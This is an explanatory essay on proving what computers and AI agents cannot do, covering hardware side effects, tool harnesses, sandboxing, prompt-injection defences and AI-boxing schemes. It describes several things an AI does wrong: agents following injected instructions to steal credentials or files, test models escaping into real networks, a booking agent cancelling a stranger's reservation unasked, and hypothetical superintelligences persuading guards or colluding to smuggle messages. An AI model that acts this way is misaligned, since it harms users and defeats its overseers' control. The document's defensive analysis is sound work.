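Separation also affects how much a fault can do. If the kernel is all that keeps a program from using a network card, one flipped bit in a page table may give the program access. If the computer has no network card, flipped bits can't create one, and at worst the program gains complete control of the computer and can use whatever the remaining parts happen to emit. Removing the card therefore makes the conclusion depend much less on premise 2, although it doesn't restore that premise.

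### Simpler hardware

A processor that never executes instructions until it has confirmed they are needed leaves no traces of cancelled instructions, so it avoids both Spectre and Meltdown, but it is slower. Designers can avoid Rowhammer by using static memory, which holds each bit in a small circuit that needs no refreshing, but this typically takes six transistors per bit, where ordinary memory takes one transistor and a capacitor. Both options may suit a small device that guards something important, but would be very expensive for a data centre.

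Simpler hardware also makes the list of operations easier to check, but hardware with a short description can still have many side effects. Thompson's circuit had only 100 cells, and its wiring fitted on a page. Wide electrical margins matter more than simplicity for limiting side effects. Of the 19 modules in which Kim and colleagues found no errors, most were the oldest from their manufacturers. Memory cells have since become smaller and closer together, so each holds less charge and disturbs its neighbours more.

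### How many surprises to expect

A designer should expect more than one further surprise, though nobody can say how many. Twelve years after the 2014 survey, researchers were still finding new forms of Rowhammer, many of which got past defences that manufacturers had added in response to earlier ones. New forms of Spectre have also kept appearing since 2018.

The physical effects behind these attacks were mostly familiar. Memory manufacturers had known since the first commercial chips that cells could disturb each other, and they tested for it. Seaborn and Dullien suspect that manufacturers treated this only as a reliability problem. Reliability tests use ordinary workloads, which rarely open the same row hundreds of thousands of times between refreshes. An attacker searches for access patterns that cause errors, much as the genetic algorithms kept whatever raised the score.

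A designer can therefore look for the next unexpected behaviour among known effects that are currently too weak to matter, starting with the hardware that an untrusted program shares with something it must not affect. Each new generation of hardware needs its own check, because a manufacturer can shrink the margins without changing the instruction set.

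## What can an AI model do when it acts only through the tools it is given?

A language model's only direct effect is to produce text. Other software turns some of that text into actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Ruling out a behaviour by an AI agent therefore requires examining that software and what it can reach, which is much easier than working out what the model has learned.

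### From text to actions

To generate each token, a computer converts the text so far into numbers and combines them with the model's weights in a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, producing a score for every possible next token. Ordinary software then picks a token, usually one with a high score, and adds it to the text. Changing the weights changes the scores, but cannot make the arithmetic open a file or send a packet.

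The software that turns this text into actions is called the harness. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, describe the loop that it runs:

1. The harness puts together a text that contains the user's request, some standing instructions and a description of each tool.
2. The model produces more text.
3. If this text requests a tool in the right format, the harness runs the tool with the details the model supplied.
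4. The harness adds the tool's result to the text and returns to step 2, until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches a limit.

Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of an operating system, the tools to system calls and the harness to the kernel. An agent's instruction set is then its list of tools, and the usual induction applies. Suppose P is a statement about the world outside the model that is true at the start and that only the agent could make false, such as "every event now in the calendar is still there". In each round, the harness runs either no tool, which leaves P true, or one tool from the list. If every tool preserves P whatever details the model supplies, P is true after every round.

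This proof covers each tool and makes no assumptions about the model, so it holds whatever the weights contain. It would hold even if someone had secretly trained the model to do damage, or if the model's output were random text.

Developers often write rules such as "never delete files" into the text that a model receives, but a proof that the model cannot take some action can't rely on them. Pirch and colleagues point out that such rules only guide the model's output, and that later text can override them. They also tested four popular agents and found that in all four, the code that restricts access to files runs with the same privileges as the code that processes input, whereas an operating system would separate the two.

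### Abilities and affordances

People who audit AI systems distinguish what a model is able to do from what its surroundings let it do. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, call the second its affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that are available to it. They then distinguish three sets of behaviours:

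- Absolute abilities are everything the system could do given any affordances at all. A model that knows how to browse the web has this ability even while its weights sit unused on a disk.
- Contextual abilities are what it could do right now, with its current affordances. Without an internet connection, browsing is not among them.
- Reachable abilities also include what it could do with affordances it could obtain from where it is. A model that can't add two six-digit numbers could still do so if it can browse to a website with a calculator.

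An argument that rules out a behaviour has to cover every ability the agent could gain through its tools. A list of the tools it has today is not enough if it can use one of them to get another, just as a list of a program's permissions can leave out much of its authority.

Training can greatly increase a model's absolute abilities without changing its affordances. If no tool can produce an effect, a better model with the same tools can't produce it either. But a better model might find a way to produce an effect that was always possible with those tools and that the old model never found. Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing every decision to expand a system's affordances, including a decision to release it to more people.

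### A calendar and a command line

Suppose an agent has two tools. "Read calendar" returns the events on a given day, and "add event" takes a day, a time and a title. The agent can put events in one calendar and show text to its user. It can't delete an event, send an email or read a file, because neither tool does any of these things. It could still use "add event" to enter a meeting that doesn't exist, or ten thousand of them.

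Even this short list needs checking, because a tool can do more than its name suggests. Many calendar services email an invitation to each guest at an event. If "add event" also accepts a list of guests, the agent can send a message of its choice to any address. Whoever checks the list has to read the tool's code and find out what the calendar service does with each request.

Now add a third tool, "run command", which passes any text to the computer's command line. The list of tools is only one entry longer, but the list of effects now includes everything the operating system permits for the account the agent uses:

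| Effect | Two calendar tools | With a command line |
|---|---|---|
| Add an event | Yes | Yes |
| Delete an event | No | Yes, if the account has a login for the calendar |
| Read the user's files | No | Yes |
| Send data to a stranger | Only if events can have guests | Yes |
| Install new programs | No | Usually |
| Change the harness's settings | No | Yes, unless something protects them |

The last two rows also break premise 5, because the agent could give itself new tools.

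Security guidance therefore favours narrow tools. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by OWASP, a non-profit that lists common software risks, uses the example of an agent that has to write its output to a file. A developer could let the agent do this through a command line, but then the agent could run any other command too. A tool that only writes files is safer. Google's Android Developers page *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives app developers the same advice. SC Media reports that excessive agency ranks third on OWASP's 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models.

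This advice is hard to apply to the agents that people find most useful. A programming agent has to run compilers, tests and package installers, and nobody can write a separate tool for every program it might need. Narrow tools can also combine into a general one. If an agent can write files and run a project's tests, it can write any program and run it as a test.

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, runs on the user's own computer with access to files, a command line and the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, says that coding agents are of limited use without this access. The company at first made the agent ask before writing files, running commands or using the network, but users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw. Permission requests fell by 84% after the company added a sandbox, where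 the agent can read files but can write only inside its working directory and, by default, cannot use the network.

When a model has a command line inside a sandbox, the list of tools rules out little. Any argument that the model can't do something then has to rest on what the operating system allows the commands to do, for instance through system-call filters and rules about files.

### AgentBound

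Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program called an MCP server offers tools such as "read file" or "fetch web page", and the harness passes the model's requests to it. Anyone can publish a server, and most run on the user's computer with all of the user's permissions. A weather server run this way could read private files, even if none of its tool descriptions mention doing so.

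*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) puts each server in a container that starts with no permissions. The server comes with a list of the kinds of access it needs, and the user fills in the details, such as which directory or which website. The container blocks everything else. In the paper's example, an agent documents code using one server that reads files and another that fetches web pages. If an attacker has planted instructions to erase the code and send it to a strange address, the model may try to follow them, but the first server can only read the code and the second can only contact the documentation site.

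To test the container, they wrote a malicious server that tries to steal a private key and ran it in three ways:

| Access | Could the server read the key? | Could it send the key? |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Network blocked | Yes | No |
| Network and key file blocked | No | No |

In the second case, the server can read the key, but the theft fails because it also requires a connection. A designer can rule out a harmful outcome by removing any one of the operations it requires.

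But most servers need both kinds of access. Bühler and colleagues examined automatically generated lists for 296 popular servers and found that 83.1% needed outgoing network connections and 74.1% needed to read files, so at least 57% must need both. For these servers, security depends on which files and addresses the user approves.

The container blocked nine attacks in tests on servers that other researchers had made malicious or vulnerable. In one attack, a map-search server built an unpermitted internet address from character codes while it was running. Someone reading the code might have missed this, but the firewall only had to compare the address with the permitted one.

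Other attacks succeeded because they needed no forbidden access. One server offered only the time of day, but its tool description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, which the model followed using a different, legitimate server. A second server needed database access to work, and a flaw let attackers insert their own commands into its queries. Some attacks changed only what the model wrote, and Bühler and colleagues place these outside AgentBound's scope.

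On a Mac, the restrictions added an average of only 0.6 milliseconds to each operation. But their guarantees depend on the container software Docker and the Linux kernel working correctly. The container also installs the server's code before it turns on the firewall, so the guarantee about network access begins only after installation. If a package can run code while it installs, the base case of the induction may already be false.

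### CaMeL

The attack through the time server is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. A list of permitted tools doesn't prevent this, because the injected instructions can make the model misuse a tool it needs. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, addresses this by setting a shorter list of actions for each request before the model reads any untrusted text.

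CaMeL uses two models. The planning model receives the user's request but none of the data, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A second model, which has no tools, processes the data. If the user asks CaMeL to send a colleague called Julie a summary of all job applicants, the program might fetch the records from the database, have the second model summarise them, and send Julie the summary. An applicant who writes "email these records to me" in an application form might change the summary, but can't add an email step to the program, because the planning model never receives the form.

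Each request's program is in effect a new instruction set, which ordinary software enforces. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the program runs, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. If the program pays an invoice when it is overdue and otherwise does nothing, a forged invoice can cause a payment, but only one that the program already allowed for.

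Data can also cause harm by changing the details of a permitted action, such as the address on an email. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before every tool call, a small function checks the labels and allows or refuses the call. For example, it could refuse to email private data to anyone not allowed to read it.

Independent tests found that this stops attacks but also prevents a lot of legitimate work. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) gives almost the same figures. The results vary with the models and the set-up, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. According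 to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median task with CaMeL took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence.

Some tasks fail because of the design itself. The planning model has to write its program before it sees any data, so it can't handle a request such as "do whatever the next item on my to-do list says". It also has to know the format of each tool's results in advance, which the usual tool descriptions leave out. Other tasks fail because of the checks on data. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with the checks switched on. An alternative design completed about twice as many by letting a program declare chosen pieces of data trustworthy, but this measurably reduced security.

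Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduces task completion less when the models are stronger. They tested five models as teams of agents, in which one agent passes parts of a job to others, with CaMeL's data checks switched off. On 112 professional tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

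They also showed that CaMeL's guarantee for single agents doesn't extend to a team. In their version of the job-applicant example, one agent reads the database, a second sends messages and a third coordinates the work. The coordinating agent's program inserts the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent, whose planning model then reads the summary as part of a trusted request. If the summary contains an instruction hidden by an applicant, the planning model may add a step that emails the records to a stranger, even though every agent keeps to its own program.

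Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If a team has at least two agents and one untrusted tool, and users can ask for fairly ordinary combinations of steps, then some request will let untrusted data shape another agent's program. Their remedy is to give agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and to refuse any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests with 949 attacks on each model, they measured how often the attacks succeeded:

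| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Two channels between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to the model might still succeed. A record of good behaviour is a different kind of evidence from a restriction that makes bad behaviour impossible.

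CaMeL's guarantee also holds only if tool descriptions are trustworthy, because the planning model has to read them. The time server that redirected cryptocurrency transfers hid its instructions in a tool description. CaMeL would stop that attack only if one of its checks forbade the transfer.

### Containment in Anthropic's products

Anthropic draws the same distinction between tendencies and hard limits. Training and automatic filters affect what its model Claude tends to do, while sandboxes and network controls determine what it can reach. In one set of prompt-injection tests, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but an attacker who made 100 attempts, adapting each time, succeeded 5–6% of the time.

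Filters can also fail when the request comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked routine. The instructions included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 trials. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have prevented this, by blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of reach.

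Anthropic uses a different boundary for each product. On its chat website, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's computers, where the code can't reach the user's files. Claude Code's sandbox is on the user's computer. Claude Cowork is for office work, and its users may be unable to judge whether a command is safe, so it runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders they have chosen. But MCP servers on the user's computer run outside that virtual machine, so its limits don't apply to them.

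Cowork's virtual machine could contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own, which the product needs to work. Someone outside the company found that this access was enough to steal files. A malicious document in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The network control allowed the upload because it went to an approved address. Sandlock's developers had warned of this kind of leak.

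Anthropic now recommends treating each address on its list as permission to use every function available there. It had previously thought of the addresses as destinations. A list with the single entry "may contact Anthropic" therefore also gave permission to upload files to any Anthropic account. The company fixed the problem with a program that inspects requests to its service and passes only those that carry the virtual machine's own credentials.

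Three other flaws in Claude Code arose at the start of a session, when the software read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project. Those settings could run code. As with seL4's start-up code, a restriction can't rule out what happens before it takes effect. Anthropic reports that well-established components, such as virtual machines and system-call filters, were dependable and that the weaknesses were in the parts it built itself.

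### The gym booking

An agent can also do harm without prompt injection or a sandbox breach. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition for AI security, describes a consumer agent built on Claude that was booking a gym class. The agent found that the gym's system let it cancel anyone's reservation, and it cancelled a stranger's without being asked. It needed access to the booking system to do its job, so no sandbox that let it book the class would have stopped the cancellation.

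A designer listing this tool's effects would probably have written "cancels the user's reservation", but the tool could cancel any reservation, so premise 2 was false. Like the compiler in the confused deputy story, the gym's system used its own permissions without checking whose request it was carrying out.

CoSAI distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do with it. It recommends tying each permission to a particular user, action and resource, and never letting an agent pass on more authority than it has. OWASP advises that the system receiving a request should check it, instead of relying on the model to decide what is allowed. With such a check, the gym's system would have refused the cancellation no matter what the agent sent.

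### Measuring access

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed that September, premise 3 was false, because a misconfiguration had connected supposedly isolated test environments to the internet. The company also criticised the models' behaviour, but believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had really been isolated. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's models instead got out through an unknown software flaw, so in that case premise 2 was false.

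In Anthropic's incidents, the instructions stated that the models had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the environments knew this was untrue until Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs. Anyone who relied on the written description could have used valid reasoning to rule out actions on the internet and still been wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand could have helped prevent the incidents.

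A configuration file records the access somebody intended a program to have. Whether the program can reach the internet also depends on the machine, the network around it and any changes others have made to either, so the only way to find out is to test it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on the environment's configuration. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation, and to have the model itself look for ways out first, under close supervision and without internet access. CoSAI recommends automated checks before each run to confirm, from inside the sandbox, that network connections fail and forbidden files are inaccessible. It also advises treating every permitted connection as a possible way out, including the connection to the model.

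The same approach works for tools. A developer of the booking agent could have created two test accounts and checked whether one could cancel the other's reservation.

One successful connection refutes a claim of isolation, but measurements can't prove the claim, however many attempts fail, for the reason Anderson gave about tiger teams. They therefore can't replace the exclusion argument, though they can expose a false premise before anyone relies on it. Their results also go out of date as soon as someone changes the network, so Anthropic has added an automatic monitor that ends a test and alerts a person if a model unexpectedly gains internet access.

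## Does the bound hold for a machine more intelligent than its designers?

The proof that the counter machine never sends a packet covers every program, including any more intelligent than the people who built the machine. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro rely on this feature of proofs in *Provably safe systems* (2023), which calls for designs that stay safe even against a hostile artificial general intelligence (AGI).

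Intelligence can't invalidate the induction, but it can help a program find that one of the five premises is false, or persuade someone to make one false.

### Not knowing the next move

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligent system will do, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person can make such predictions.

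This proof is about people who predict by thinking. Someone could instead find out what a program will do by running a copy of it on the same inputs, which takes no intelligence. The proof concerns the machine's decisions as a whole, so some of them may still be easy to predict. Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict better than chance.

The conclusion is still plausible, but it has little bearing on whether behaviours can be ruled out. The developers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, couldn't tell which move it would make next. Yet anyone who knows the rules can be sure that a bishop that starts on a white square will never reach a black one, because bishops move only diagonally and each diagonal step leads to a square of the same colour. This is a proof by induction with a single case, and it holds for beginners, for Deep Blue and for a perfect player.

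In the same way, not knowing which of its permitted actions a machine will choose doesn't give it any new ones.

Yampolskiy quotes a similar idea from Michael Nielsen, who argued that even if AI made the future much harder to predict, people could still work on "excluding some possibilities", for instance by the laws of physics. But Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability means AI can never be 100% safe. That conclusion doesn't follow if the only danger is an effect that none of the machine's actions can produce.

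People can often predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Deep Blue's developers, for example, expected it to win at chess but couldn't predict its moves. Likewise, we should expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to find a way to produce an effect it is pursuing, if one exists. An ordinary program, by contrast, may run for years in a sandbox that has a gap and never use it.

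*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes an imagined AGI trained to get the highest possible score in the video game Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already used bugs in the game to run their own code, which lets them raise the score to 2^31 − 1, the largest number that fits in the score field. But if the software around the game copies the score into a larger field before the AGI receives it, a higher score is possible. To get one, the AGI might exploit a flaw in the program that imitates the games console and end up running code on the server, even though nobody had given it the goal of escaping.

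### Rich domains

A more serious worry is that the designers' list may leave out things they could never have thought of. Arbital is an online reference work for which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, wrote many entries from 2015 on. Its entry *Cognitive uncontainability* defines an agent as cognitively uncontainable if people can't think of all the strategies it might use. This is usually because the agent is more intelligent than they are, but a less intelligent agent can also surprise them by searching part of a large space of possible strategies that they find difficult to search. In tic-tac-toe, the space is small enough for people to play perfectly, so even a superintelligence that keeps to the rules can't do better than draw against them.

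Arbital calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it knows facts that people don't, and can use them in strategies that people wouldn't recognise in advance would work. Someone in the 11th century might think of cooling a house with water from a river, but they wouldn't see from a drawing of an air conditioner that it would cool the house, because they wouldn't know the facts that explain why it works. A designer who tries to list every way a computer can affect its surroundings may likewise miss some that depend on facts the designer doesn't know.

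Whether people can contain an agent in this sense also depends on the domain in which it acts. A domain is rich, relative to us, if it meets two conditions:

- The space of strategies is too large and irregular for us to find all the best ones.
- What we know about how the domain works gives us no easy way to prove that some event can't happen or some goal can't be reached.

The second condition amounts to having no simple exclusion argument. Chess meets the first condition, but it fails the second if the goal is to move a bishop to a square of the other colour. So a domain can be rich for one goal and not for another.

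Yudkowsky arranges examples on a spectrum: logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess, logical go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the internet and the real world. "Logical" means only the rules of the game count. Real-world tic-tac-toe comes after logical go, although tic-tac-toe is a far simpler game, because real players can do things the rules don't mention. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess, including bribing, drugging or shooting the opponent, and moving the pieces when nobody is looking. It also lists turning circuits into a radio to get onto the internet, much as Bird and Layzell's circuits became radio receivers.

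The title's claim rests on the fact that most things in the world affect many other things. Arbital makes "almost all" more definite by recommending that we give every superintelligence at least a 1/3 probability of being cognitively uncontainable, unless its options are no more complicated than those of a machine that only proves theorems.

No calculation supports the figure of 1/3, so it is best read as advice to be cautious. It is also the probability that we can't think of all the machine's strategies, and some of those strategies might still fail. Arbital's own example shows that being able to influence something isn't enough to control it. Throwing a pebble on Earth slightly changes the gravitational pull on the moon, but we don't expect any AI to control something on the moon by throwing pebbles.

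### Which premises are at risk

The counter machine as described on paper is like logical chess, while a computer in a room is like a real game. The table shows where each worry affects the exclusion argument:

| Worry | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tell which permitted action the machine will choose | None |
| The machine combines permitted operations in a way nobody imagined | None, because the induction covers every combination |
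| It finds an operation that is missing from the list | 1 |
| An operation has a physical effect that its description leaves out | 2 |
| Something outside the machine responds to it in a way nobody listed | 3 |
| It persuades a reader | 4, and also 3 if nobody listed the reader |
| It gets someone to give it a new operation | 5 |

Strong uncontainability mainly threatens premises 1 to 3, since a fact the designer doesn't know can make any of them false. But a machine may not need unknown facts. Babcock and colleagues say that "in principle" a program with no calls to network functions shouldn't be able to make a connection, however clever it is. They then list known loopholes, such as memory errors in languages like C++, Rowhammer, and developers who connect an isolated computer to something else to get round a technical problem.

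### Limits that apply to every machine

Fox points out that people have often been wrong to say that no machine would ever do some particular thing, such as invent logical proofs or beat a top professional at go. But Fox is confident that no machine, however intelligent, will break the laws of physics or compute a function that no Turing machine can compute.

The first limit holds because machines are physical devices. If something seemingly non-physical affected the world, physicists would treat it as evidence of new physics, as they did when Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory. For the second limit, Fox argues that quantum mechanics seems to underlie everything in the universe. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. So even a process that threw particles into a black hole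 would compute nothing that a Turing machine couldn't.

These limits do little to support the five premises. The first refers to the true laws of physics, which Fox says people may never fully know, while a designer's list can rely only on the known laws. The second rules out very little that people worry about. For example, a superintelligence couldn't solve the halting problem, but writing a persuasive letter doesn't require solving it.

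Yampolskiy quotes both sides of the dispute over how far we can rely on known physics. One side argues that we seem to understand chemistry well enough to say that no agent could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The other argues that people in the 10th century couldn't have contained people from the 20th, and that every generation may be tempted to think it is the first to know the real laws of the universe.

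An online discussion about a sealed room for a superintelligence raised the same question. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a vacuum, a concrete wall, a second vacuum, another concrete wall and a Faraday cage. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, explosives destroy everything. The designer assumed that information can leave the room only through moving matter, light or gravitational waves, and argued that the room blocks or drowns out all three. A critic replied that the designer had shown only that escape is impossible under some model of physics, and that a superintelligence might understand physics better than we do.

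The designer agreed, but thought the assumption was extremely likely to be true. That seems a reasonable way to use an exclusion argument. The argument can't remove the uncertainty about physics, but it depends on how information can travel rather than on everything a superintelligence might think of.

### Limiting the hardware or the abilities

Some people have suggested limiting how intelligent the machine can become, so that it can't find the gaps. One proposal starts from the Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982 with 64 kilobytes of memory. An uncompressed vocabulary of 20,000 words wouldn't fit in that memory, and neither would a simple physical simulation of a cube with 10 points along each side. The simulation would store nine four-byte numbers for each of the 1,000 points, in both the first state and the last. That takes 72,000 bytes, and the computer has 65,536. A program on this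 computer could therefore neither use language fluently nor plan in any detail how to affect its surroundings.

This argument uses the machine's memory, rather than its devices, to rule out behaviours. It is much weaker for larger computers, and the proposal doesn't settle the case of a cheap modern one with four gigabytes of memory. People could also connect thousands of small computers into a large one. A program doesn't have to be intelligent to do harm. The SQL Slammer worm, which disrupted much of the internet in 2003, was 376 bytes long, so ruling out harm from a Commodore 64 with a network connection still requires an argument about the connection.

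Another proposal is to build systems that are strong in one area but weak in the areas that would make them dangerous. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a possible example, because it is very useful to biologists but has no skill at persuasion. But in areas such as medical research, the useful abilities may be hard to separate from the ones that could do damage. A system may also gain abilities when someone makes it part of a larger system.

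It is also harder to show that a machine lacks an ability than to show that it lacks a device. We can open a computer's case and see that there is no network card. To find out whether a large neural network lacks an ability, we usually have to test it, and it may fail the test only because we asked in the wrong way.

### The reader as a device

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examine the oracle, an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions, whatever its intelligence. They conclude that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

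The person who reads an oracle's answers can use other computers, spend money and open doors, so the machine's authority includes everything its messages can get this reader to do. Adding the reader to the list of connections helps very little, because premise 2 then requires a description of how the reader would respond to every possible message.

Premise 4 also fails if the behaviour we want to rule out is "persuades someone", because the same sentence may persuade one reader but not another.

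Yudkowsky tested how well people resist persuasion to let an AI out of its box. In *Shut up and do the impossible*, he describes meeting someone who couldn't imagine any combination of words that would overcome a firm resolution. They agreed that Yudkowsky would play the AI and the other person would get $10 for keeping it in the box. Babcock and colleagues report that Yudkowsky persuaded people to let the AI out, and that others have replicated the result.

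The players agreed not to reveal what they said, so nobody else can judge how the persuasion worked or whether it would work on most people. The results are still some evidence that a human using only text can talk people out of a decision they made in advance, and a superintelligence could presumably do it better.

Babcock and colleagues suggest that above some level of intelligence, people shouldn't have two-way conversations with an AGI they don't trust. Above a higher level, they should take great care even with log files and performance figures. Images are risky too, since they can contain a hidden message for a person or exploit a flaw in the software that displays them. The proposed container has several layers that an AGI has to break through one after another. But an AGI that gains control through its output can bypass some of them, so this route is especially important to defend.

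Some later designs are meant to remove the machine's motive for persuading anyone. In one, the oracle earns its reward only when nobody reads the answer. This might work, but it depends on predicting what the machine will try to do, and an exclusion argument was supposed to avoid such predictions.

### Counting the possible messages

We can limit a reader's responses to a machine without understanding the reader. If the machine's output consists of k bits, it can send at most 2^k different messages. If people decide in advance how to respond to each message, and keep to those decisions, the machine can cause at most 2^k different responses, however intelligent it is. If they have also checked that all of those responses are acceptable, the machine can't cause an unacceptable one.

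A single yes-or-no answer has only two possibilities to check, but a sequence of 100 has 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, which is too many for anyone to check.

If the reader can also distinguish 1,000 different reply times, the machine can choose one of 2,000 combinations of answer and time. The choice of time adds log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, to each answer:

| Output | Possible messages | Bits |
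|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer at a fixed time | 2 | 1 |
| One answer at any of 1,000 times | 2,000 | about 11 |
| 100 answers at fixed times | about 10^30 | 100 |
| 100 answers, each at any of 1,000 times | about 10^330 | about 1,097 |
| A page of 3,000 characters from a set of 64, at a fixed time | about 10^5,418 | 18,000 |

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), the AI researcher Paul Christiano puts a filter between the machine and the reader so that the machine can't convey information through the timing of its answer. The filter accepts messages for, say, ten minutes and always reports the result after exactly ten minutes. It also has to report a refusal to answer as a "no", because silence would otherwise be a third message.

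Counting the machine's answers is useful even when people can't check every one. Suppose someone secretly replaces the machine with a fair coin and tosses it for each of k yes-or-no answers. The coin has a 1/2^k probability of giving exactly the answers the machine would have given. So if the machine's answers would lead to a disaster with probability p, the coin's answers would lead to one with probability at least p/2^k. A disaster is therefore at most 2^k times as likely with the machine as with the coin.

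Suppose the coin would cause a disaster once in a million times. One answer from a superintelligence could then cause it at most twice in a million times, and ten answers at most 1,024 times in a million, or about once in a thousand. For twenty answers, the limit is above 100%, so it rules nothing out.

This result requires no assumptions about the machine's motives or about how easily people are persuaded. But someone still has to estimate how dangerous it would be to decide by coin flip, and that depends on the question. If doctors ask which of two drugs to give to a million patients, and one is a poison, the coin picks the poison half the time, so the bound allows the machine to pick it every time. A one-bit answer limits the machine to two outcomes, but people still have to make sure that neither would be a disaster.

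The count also grows with use, even if the machine is replaced after each question, because the readers remember the earlier answers and may act on all of them together.

### Releasing only answers that pass a check

A check can make a long answer less risky by leaving the machine fewer choices. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposes releasing an answer only if a program has verified it. But if the problem has several solutions, the machine can still influence people by choosing which one to give them. A theorem may have many valid proofs, and Christiano warns that one of them might contain an encoded threat that tricks people into giving the machine more influence.

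If only one answer can pass the check, the machine can choose only whether to give it. For example, people could ask for the prime factors of a large number, in increasing order and in a fixed format. The answer may be hundreds of digits long, but the machine controls only one bit. The answer can still be harmful, because whoever chose the question influences its content. If the number is part of a bank's encryption key, its factors would let a thief break the encryption.

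Christiano also suggests a way to get a whole proof out through a filter that reports only "yes" or "no". People first ask whether there is a proof one bit long, then two bits, and so on. The filter answers "yes" only if the machine gives it a valid proof of that length. Once they know the length, they ask whether there is such a proof beginning with 0. If not, they try 1, and they repeat this for each later bit until they have the whole proof. They use a new machine for each question, releasing it if it succeeds and destroying it if it fails. A faster version needs about 80 questions for a proof a trillion bits long.

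If every machine supplies a proof whenever it can, the result is the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs they could find, and no machine has any choice about it. But a machine can withhold a proof, which makes the filter return "no" and sends the search elsewhere. By withholding proofs at the right points, the machines could together steer the search to a proof that contains a message.

Christiano assumed that each machine would care more about its own release than about anything else. Commenters objected that the machines might cooperate without communicating, because each could work out what the others would do. Christiano later added that the scheme "doesn't work at all". The filter limits each answer to one bit, but the claim that no message would get through over the whole series was a prediction about the machines' motives.

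Yudkowsky thinks the Zermelo–Fraenkel (ZF) provability oracle might be narrow enough to contain. People choose a theorem in advance, and the machine writes a proof of it from the ZF axioms. A verifier checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite, a mixture that burns hot enough to melt steel, then destroys the verifier before anyone can read the proof.

If the verifier is correct, a 1 means that the theorem follows from the axioms, even if the machine is hostile. A 0 doesn't show that no proof exists, because the machine may have failed to find one or may have withheld it. The machine might exploit a bug in the verifier, like the flaws in Lean's checker, though a small verifier that has itself been proved correct might prevent this.

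### The cost in usefulness

Restrictions this tight remove most of the reasons for building the machine. In Yudkowsky's imaginary conversation about the provability oracle, one speaker accepts that the complete system might work but complains that it is useless, because researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they need and most of their work is thinking up theorems. The other speaker replies that the oracle could greatly advance mathematics. But if it also suggested which theorems to prove, it would again have a wide choice of messages.

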